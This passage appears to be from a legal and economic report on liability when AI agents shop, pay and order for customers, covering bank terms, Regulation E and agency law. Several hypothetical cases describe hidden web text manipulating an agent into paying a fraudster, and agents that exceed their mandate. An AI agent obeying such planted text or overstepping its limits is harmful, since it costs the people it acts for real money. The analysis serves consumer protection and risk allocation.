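| Admit 20%, catch 40% | $20 | $60 | More than $1 |
| Admit 80%, catch 10% | $80 | $90 | More than $1 |
| Admit 80%, catch 40% | $80 | $60 | None |

In the first row, a developer that hides its agent earns an extra $70 and gets caught ten times, so only a penalty above $7 each time would deter it. Shops can reduce the penalty needed to $1 by catching four times as many hidden agents or by admitting four times as many declared ones. Admitting more declared agents is much easier, because a shop can do that today, whereas developers try to evade detection.

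The August decision may have strengthened developers' incentive to hide their agents. Ropes & Gray advise developers that they face less risk under the CFAA if the customer's device contacts the website, and that they might lose in court if their agent contacts it directly. But agents that run on a company's own servers are often best able to sign their requests. The decision therefore gives some legal protection to the design that websites find hardest to recognise. Amazon's contract claims could offset this if a court awards damages for concealing an agent.

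### Limits that apply to everyone

Loosemore proposes that organisations prepare both for agents that identify themselves and for agents that do not. When an agent identifies itself, the organisation checks its operator's signature and whether the customer's permission covers the action, and keeps a record. The organisation also limits any action with serious consequences, whoever seems to be taking it. It might set a spending cap, ask the customer to confirm, send her a receipt and give her a way to undo the action. The organisation then treats a login as evidence of who controls the account, but not as evidence that a human took the action.

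The bearings supplier could apply this by phoning the buyer about any order above $10,000 or to a new address. If 12 of its 400 monthly orders met either condition and each call took five minutes, the calls would take an hour a month. The supplier should not rely on an "Are you sure?" button, because an agent in Petra Lang's browser could click it, or on an emailed code if the agent can read her email.

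The limits need to be as strict for website orders as for orders from declared agents. If the supplier required a signed mandate from agents but let anyone with a password order $60,000 of bearings, a fraudster would log in with a password to avoid needing a mandate.

Limits on large actions do little to control many small ones. One Dutch municipality received 400% more objections to its property-tax valuations after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each objection may have been legitimate, and a spending cap would not have reduced the municipality's workload. Loosemore acknowledges that his proposal won't solve this problem, and he doesn't know whether methods developed for payments will suit health care or welfare benefits.

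A supplier could also use these limits to encourage agents to identify themselves. It might normally phone about every order above $2,000, but only about those above $8,000 if the agent presents a mandate the supplier can verify. Lang would get fewer calls if her software vendor identified its agent, which would give the vendor a commercial reason to do so.

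## Banks' terms for customers' AI agents in autumn 2026

Like Amazon, banks have difficulty recognising an agent that logs in as the customer, but they have more to lose because the agent may be able to empty the customer's account. In autumn 2026, several large American banks responded by restricting agents and rewriting their contracts so that customers pay for their agents' mistakes. Federal law limits such terms for personal accounts, but businesses have much less protection.

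### What the agreements say

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November 2026. According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), Section 15 treats anything a customer's AI agent submits as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". If a customer asks an agent to pay a $180 electricity bill and it pays $1,800, the contract treats the customer as having authorized the $1,800 payment. The bank also says it does not monitor or screen what agents do, even if someone has manipulated them. If hidden text on a web page tricked the agent into paying a fraudster, the contract would leave the customer with that loss too.

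Wells Fargo's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is worded more gently. It says that an agent's requests "may be treated as if they came directly from you", so a customer who read only this summary could easily think the bank would decide case by case. The bank also reserves the right to block particular AI tools.

To end an agent's access, the customer must withdraw its authority, keep evidence that she did so, and tell the bank. Suppose Dana deletes the agent's app on Monday but doesn't tell the bank until Thursday. If the agent's operator still has her password and the agent makes a payment on Wednesday, she is responsible for it under the contract. She would be wise to change her password on Monday too.

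Citi (2026) added a section on outside agents to its online agreement in November. The section cautions customers against using these agents and makes customers responsible for what the agents do. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that customers are responsible even if someone hacks the agent. PNC and Citizens also changed their terms, following JPMorgan and Bank of America.

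The new clauses about AI agents mostly extend an old rule about people to software. Citizens hardly needed one, because its terms from March 2026 already made customers responsible for anyone they gave their password to, "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization", and let the bank rely on the password as the customer's signature. Wells Fargo had a similar rule for human helpers. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for everything their helpers did, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend".

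Wells Fargo gives each human helper a separate username and password, and customers can let a helper view an account without moving money. Agents don't get separate logins, and an agent that uses Dana's can do everything she can. According to Faisal, the new terms let the bank require customers to register their agents. If it also gave each registered agent its own login, Dana could allow hers to pay up to $250 a month to the electricity company and nothing else. That limit would have stopped the $1,800 payment, whereas Section 15 only determines who pays for it.

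### Why the banks are worried

In most of the cases that worry banks, the customer has willingly given an agent their password. Mills (2026) describes banks finding such agents in customers' accounts in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios. Some agents phoned call centres or seemed to do things that nobody had asked for. Many banks can't tell whether the customer directed an agent's actions, and one executive admitted struggling to distinguish an authorised agent from one that had broken in.

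Most of this comes from unnamed sources, so it is better evidence of the banks' fears than of how often agents go wrong. Morgan Stanley, which has begun to block outside agents, said it had not seen any "rogue" ones on its platforms. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi have also restricted outside agents.

Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards allowing it, and many already give it to budgeting apps. Dana's agent could warn her that her electricity bill had doubled, but she would have to pay it herself. This seems a reasonable compromise while banks can't recognise agents reliably, but it doesn't protect her privacy, because the agent can still leak what it reads.

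### When a transfer is unauthorised

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rules under it, protect Americans from unauthorised transfers out of their personal accounts. If a thief takes $900 with Dana's debit card and she reports the card's loss within two business days of discovering it, she loses at most $50. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500. If she still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, her liability has no upper limit for later transfers that a report would have prevented.

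A transfer is *unauthorised* if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer did not benefit. But if the customer gave that person her card or password, the transfer counts as authorised, even if the person did more than she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, applies the same rule to AI agents. Dana's $1,800 payment is therefore authorised, and Wells Fargo's new clause removes no protection she had. She will have to ask the electricity company for her money back.

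The fact that an AI agent is not a person is unlikely to help Dana. If the agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held about Perplexity's assistant under a different law, she made the payment herself. If the company that runs the agent counts as the person, she gave that company her password.

If a thief steals Dana's password from the agent's operator, however, the transfer should be unauthorised, because the thief did not get the password from her. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took this view in answers to banks' questions in 2021. Under the Act, no agreement can waive a consumer's rights, and the CFPB applied this to contracts that remove protection from customers who share their account details. Citi therefore can't rely on its contract to make Dana pay for such a theft from her personal account. Wells Fargo's liability terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation",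 which avoids an open conflict with the Act, but a customer who has read that she uses agents at her own risk may never ask for a refund.

| What happens to Dana's personal account | Position under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent pays $1,800 instead of $180 | Authorised, so Dana bears the loss |
| The agent makes a payment after she has told the bank to end its access | Unauthorised |
| A hacker steals her password from the operator and uses it | Unauthorised |
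| Hidden text makes the agent pay a fraudster | Unclear |

The last case is hard because it resembles two older frauds that the law treats differently. A transfer is unauthorised if a fraudster tricks Dana into revealing her password and then uses it, but generally not if he tricks her into sending the money herself. With a manipulated agent, the fraudster decided on the payment but never had the password, and Dana had chosen the software that made it. A court would probably protect her if it thought of the agent as a hijacked computer, but not if it thought of it as a gullible assistant.

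In a lawsuit, the bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised, which may help to explain the new clauses. If a bank can't tell whether Dana, her agent or an intruder made a payment, it could argue its case much more easily under a contract that treats all her agent's payments as her own.

Regulation E does not cover business accounts. American states apply Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code to most electronic payments from these accounts. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss from a fraudulent instruction. The customer can avoid this loss only by proving that the fraudster did not get in through the customer's employees or systems, or through anyone the customer had entrusted with its payments. A manufacturer that gave its banking password to a software vendor would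 have trouble proving this if a hacker stole the password from the vendor.

### Credit cards and British accounts

A credit card protects Dana better in some disputes. She is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, and the card networks usually waive that. But under Regulation Z, the rules for credit cards, a charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks apparent authority may cover an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

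The larger advantage of a credit card is that the cardholder can dispute even a charge she authorised if the goods don't arrive or aren't what the shop agreed to supply. Regulation E gives her no such right against her bank. If Dana's agent buys running shoes that never arrive, she is better off having paid by credit card, but neither set of rules helps her if the agent orders the wrong size and the shop sends that size.

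The bank that issued the card normally refunds the customer first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the bank can then pass the loss to the shop through a *chargeback*, unless the shop can show that the payment was properly authorised. Nobody has settled what a shop must show when an agent made the payment, so the card networks are developing signed records of consent.

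American Express has gone further than the law requires. It is extending its purchase protection to transactions by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*, and lets cardholders set spending limits and preferred shops. Because it issues many of its cards and runs the network, it has more information about a disputed purchase than a bank that sees only the transfer.

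In Britain, under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It can't prove consent merely by showing that someone used the right password. A customer who was grossly negligent with her security details can lose this protection, so a refund may depend on whether giving an agent a password counts as gross negligence. The bank's contract can't remove these rights from consumers or very small businesses.

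British law also lets customers share access to their accounts without sharing a password. Under open banking, a company regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority can read a customer's account or start payments from it through a separate connection. If an unauthorised payment goes through such a company, the customer's bank refunds her first and can then recover the money from the company if it was at fault. This would work well for agents, because the customer gets her money back without first having to establish which company failed. But the refund rule covers only unauthorised payments, so Dana would still have to try to get her $1,620 back from the electricity company.

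### Whether the terms are fair

The banks have a good argument for refusing refunds when an agent simply makes a mistake. Dana chose the agent and decided what it could do, and the bank may not have known about it. If banks had to refund every mistake, customers would have less reason to choose agents carefully, and those who never used one would help pay for the refunds through higher fees.

This argument is much weaker for hacking and manipulation. Dana can't test how well an agent resists hidden text or inspect its operator's security. But her bank can see that she has never paid more than $250 for electricity, delay a payment of $1,800 and phone her. A bank that bears none of the loss has less reason to make such checks. Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that the banks are also building their own AI assistants. They may therefore gain if customers come to see outside agents as dangerous.

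Banks had time to think about consumer protection before issuing most of the new terms. The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, held a symposium on the subject a year earlier, in autumn 2025, and recorded it in *Agentic AI Payments*. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for agents were unfair. Regulators could start by asking banks to state plainly which losses the law still requires banks to refund.

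### When an order binds a company

The bearings supplier deals with companies, so it needs to know when an agent's order commits the manufacturer. An agent has *actual authority* to do what it reasonably believes its principal wants, based on what the principal has told it. If the agent exceeds that authority, the supplier may still rely on *apparent authority*, but only if the manufacturer's own words or conduct made the agent seem authorised.

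The supplier can't hold the manufacturer to the purchasing agent's own statement that it may spend up to $100,000. The supplier has a much better case if the manufacturer told it to expect orders from this agent and paid for the last six without complaint.

American law generally treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that software can form a contract for its user. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two companies' programs can make a binding contract even if no human reviewed the terms. New York has not adopted the Act, as the law firm Proskauer notes, but a similar federal law applies there.

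The Act's main exception for mistakes is narrow. A person who makes an error while dealing with another party's program can sometimes cancel if the program gave her no chance to correct it. This could cover Petra Lang if she typed 10,000 instead of 1,000 into the supplier's automated order form, but not if her own agent made the error. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of legal slides, raises the question of whether a merchant that agreed to trade electronically has also agreed to trade with AI agents. A supplier has presumably agreed if it ships goods to a buyer it knows is using an agent.

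These statutes leave courts to decide whether a strange order really counts as the manufacturer's.

### Three bad orders for bearings

Suppose the manufacturer limits its purchasing agent to $20,000 a month, and the agent exceeds its mandate by ordering $60,000 of bearings. A supplier that has seen the limit can't reasonably think the agent had permission, but one that hasn't seen it and has filled $50,000 orders before can probably insist on payment. The manufacturer can also lose its right to object by *ratifying* the order, for instance by using the bearings after it learns of the mistake. If it has to pay, it can try to recover its loss from the software vendor.

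Even an order with an obvious error may be binding. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, a trading program had sold a cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to. To decide whether the seller had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That test works for fixed rules, but nobody writes down in advance how a language model will respond to a particular price.

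Suppose *an outsider deceives the agent*. Hidden text on a parts-comparison site makes it order $15,000 of bearings for delivery to a fraudster's warehouse. The order is within the limit, the supplier is honest, and the fraudster has the goods. The supplier can probably still demand payment, because the manufacturer put the agent in a position to order. The supplier's case would be weaker if it had ignored an obvious warning, such as a new delivery address in another state. If the supplier had planted the text, it could not enforce the order.

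In the third case, *the operator's update changes the agent's behaviour*. The vendor installs a new model on Friday, and on Monday the agent buys a year's supply of bearings for $19,000 when the factory needed only $2,000 worth. The supplier did nothing wrong and saw nothing odd, so the manufacturer almost certainly has to pay. The manufacturer's claim is against the vendor, but software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. If the manufacturer pays $6,000 a year for the agent and loses $11,000 reselling bearings it can't use, it might recover just $6,000, and only if it can show that the vendor broke the contract.

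According to PYMNTS, California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI itself caused the harm. The vendor can still argue that it was careful, or that the model's developer was at fault.

### Who should bear the loss

Economists who study law often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party must also be able to pay. Synapse, for example, could not cover its customers' losses. Insurance can help if an insurer is willing to offer it.

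| Party | What it can prevent | Whether it can pay | Whether it can insure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal (the manufacturer) | Careless limits, late cancellation | Usually, though a small workshop may not | For its own losses, if an insurer can judge how it uses the agent |
| Operator (the software vendor) | Faulty updates, weak defences against hidden text | A start-up may have few assets | It has the best records of the agent's errors, but one fault can hit all its customers |
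| Model developer | Weaknesses that many agents share | Often | One fault can hit many operators at once |
| Relying party (the supplier) | Orders that break a mandate it has seen, suspicious delivery addresses | It may already have lost the goods | For single bad orders, more easily than for a wave of them |
| Payment network | Payments outside a mandate, patterns across many buyers | Usually | It can spread losses over its fees |

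On these grounds, the manufacturer should normally bear the cost of limits it set badly, and the supplier should bear the loss when it ignores a mandate it has seen. The operator should pay for losses from faulty updates. As an invented example, suppose such updates cost a vendor's 10,000 customers $50 each a year, or $500,000 in total, and $100,000 of testing would prevent four-fifths of this. No single customer would spend $100,000 to save $40, but a vendor that had to cover the losses would, because it would save $400,000.

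The developer of the model usually can't prevent a particular bad order, because it doesn't know what the factory needs or what Lang allowed. It should bear more of the loss when one weakness in the model causes the same mistake at many operators, since only the developer can fix it for all of them. A payment network can prevent many bad payments, though few bad purchases. If it tells suppliers that it has checked the mandate when it hasn't, it should pay for the loss.

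The operator can't foresee everything customers ask an agent to do, which is a reason to let it set conditions, such as a maximum order. It doesn't justify a liability cap that lets a company pay little for an expensive mistake it caused.

Principals traditionally use incentives, monitoring and the threat of punishment to control human agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that these may work badly on software that acts at great speed and whose decisions people can't interpret. He wants new technical and legal systems that make agents' activity visible and assign liability for it. If penalties can't reliably change an agent's behaviour, they have to fall on a person or company that can change the agent or switch it off.

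### Insuring an agent's mistakes

Insurance works best when losses are frequent enough to predict and don't all happen at once. Suppose that each year 1% of the vendor's 10,000 customers lose $2,000 because of an agent's mistake. The expected loss is $20 per customer, so an insurer could charge each one $30, collect $300,000 and pay out about $200,000.

A faulty update would invalidate this calculation. If it cost 4,000 customers $2,000 each in one weekend, the insurer would owe $8 million, nearly 27 years of premiums. If the fault lay in a model that several vendors used, their customers might all lose money at the same time, so covering more vendors would not be enough to protect an insurer.

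Insurers could therefore require vendors to install each update for a few customers first. If the vendor had tried the faulty update on 100 customers and it had affected the same share of them, 40 customers would have lost a total of $80,000 before anyone stopped it. The insurer could also have each customer pay the first $200 of any loss, which would give Lang a reason to set sensible limits. A small vendor would find all this easier to afford if insurers based the premium for its agent on its own record of mistakes, but a new vendor has no record and would probably have to start with low spending limits.
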